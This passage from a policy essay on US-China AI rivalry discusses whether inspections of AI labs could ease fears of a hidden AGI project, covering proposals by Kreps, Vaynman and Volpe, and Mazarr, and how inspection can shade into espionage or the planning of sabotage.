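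Kreps argues that the dangerous period is the one before AGI, when neither side knows how far the other has got, and that faster and more open development could shorten it. Brundage thinks speed is itself the problem because it leads companies to neglect safety and security. The RYAN case supports Kreps's argument for openness, since the KGB had little reliable knowledge of American intentions, but it gives much less support to the argument for speed. New missiles and a faster arms race made Soviet leaders more anxious, and a faster AI race could do the same to Chinese leaders.

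### Inspectors and spies

If governments fear hidden progress, they will want to inspect each other's labs. Hendrycks and colleagues include verification among the measures that would keep MAIM stable. But the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and both are spread throughout the economy. An inspector can count missiles and recognize what they are for, but in a data center would see rows of chips that might be running a chatbot, designing drugs or training an AGI.

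To find out which, an inspector might need to examine the algorithms, training data and records of how the chips were used, which would reveal trade secrets and possibly military weaknesses. AI Frontiers notes that there is "a fine line" between watching a rival's progress toward superintelligence and stealing the means to get there first. A Chinese inspector who learned enough to reassure Beijing might also learn enough to improve a Chinese model. Each government would therefore have good reason to treat the other's inspectors as possible spies.

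The other side would then learn very little from a refused inspection. If a lab with a secret AGI project would refuse a full inspection 95 percent of the time, and a lab hiding only trade secrets would refuse 80 percent of the time, a refusal is only about 1.2 times as likely from the first lab. It should barely raise suspicion, though a frightened government might still treat it as proof of a secret project.

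Narrower inspections could make a refusal better evidence of a secret project. To use invented figures, if inspectors checked only how much computing power a site used, an ordinary lab might refuse 10 percent of the time and a secret project 80 percent, so a refusal would be eight times as likely from the secret project. Kreps suggests tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, which can show activity without exposing a model's design. These methods would miss some advances in algorithms, so they could reduce the fear of a hidden project but not remove it.

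Vaynman and Volpe propose a different solution, an "AI cartel" of leading governments and companies that would make military AI easier to recognize. Members might agree to use special hardware or digital markers in weapons, and companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts. The plan could reduce confusion about drones and other weapons, but it would help much less with an unreleased general-purpose model, which could switch from civilian to military use within a day without any change to its hardware.

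Mazarr would begin with formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programs. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he would combine them with better intelligence and stronger defenses. But intelligence about a rival's AI program can help a government plan an attack as well as reassure it. An inspector who confirms that a data center is harmless also learns where its power lines and cooling systems are, and a government that believes in deterrence by sabotage has good reason to record their locations.
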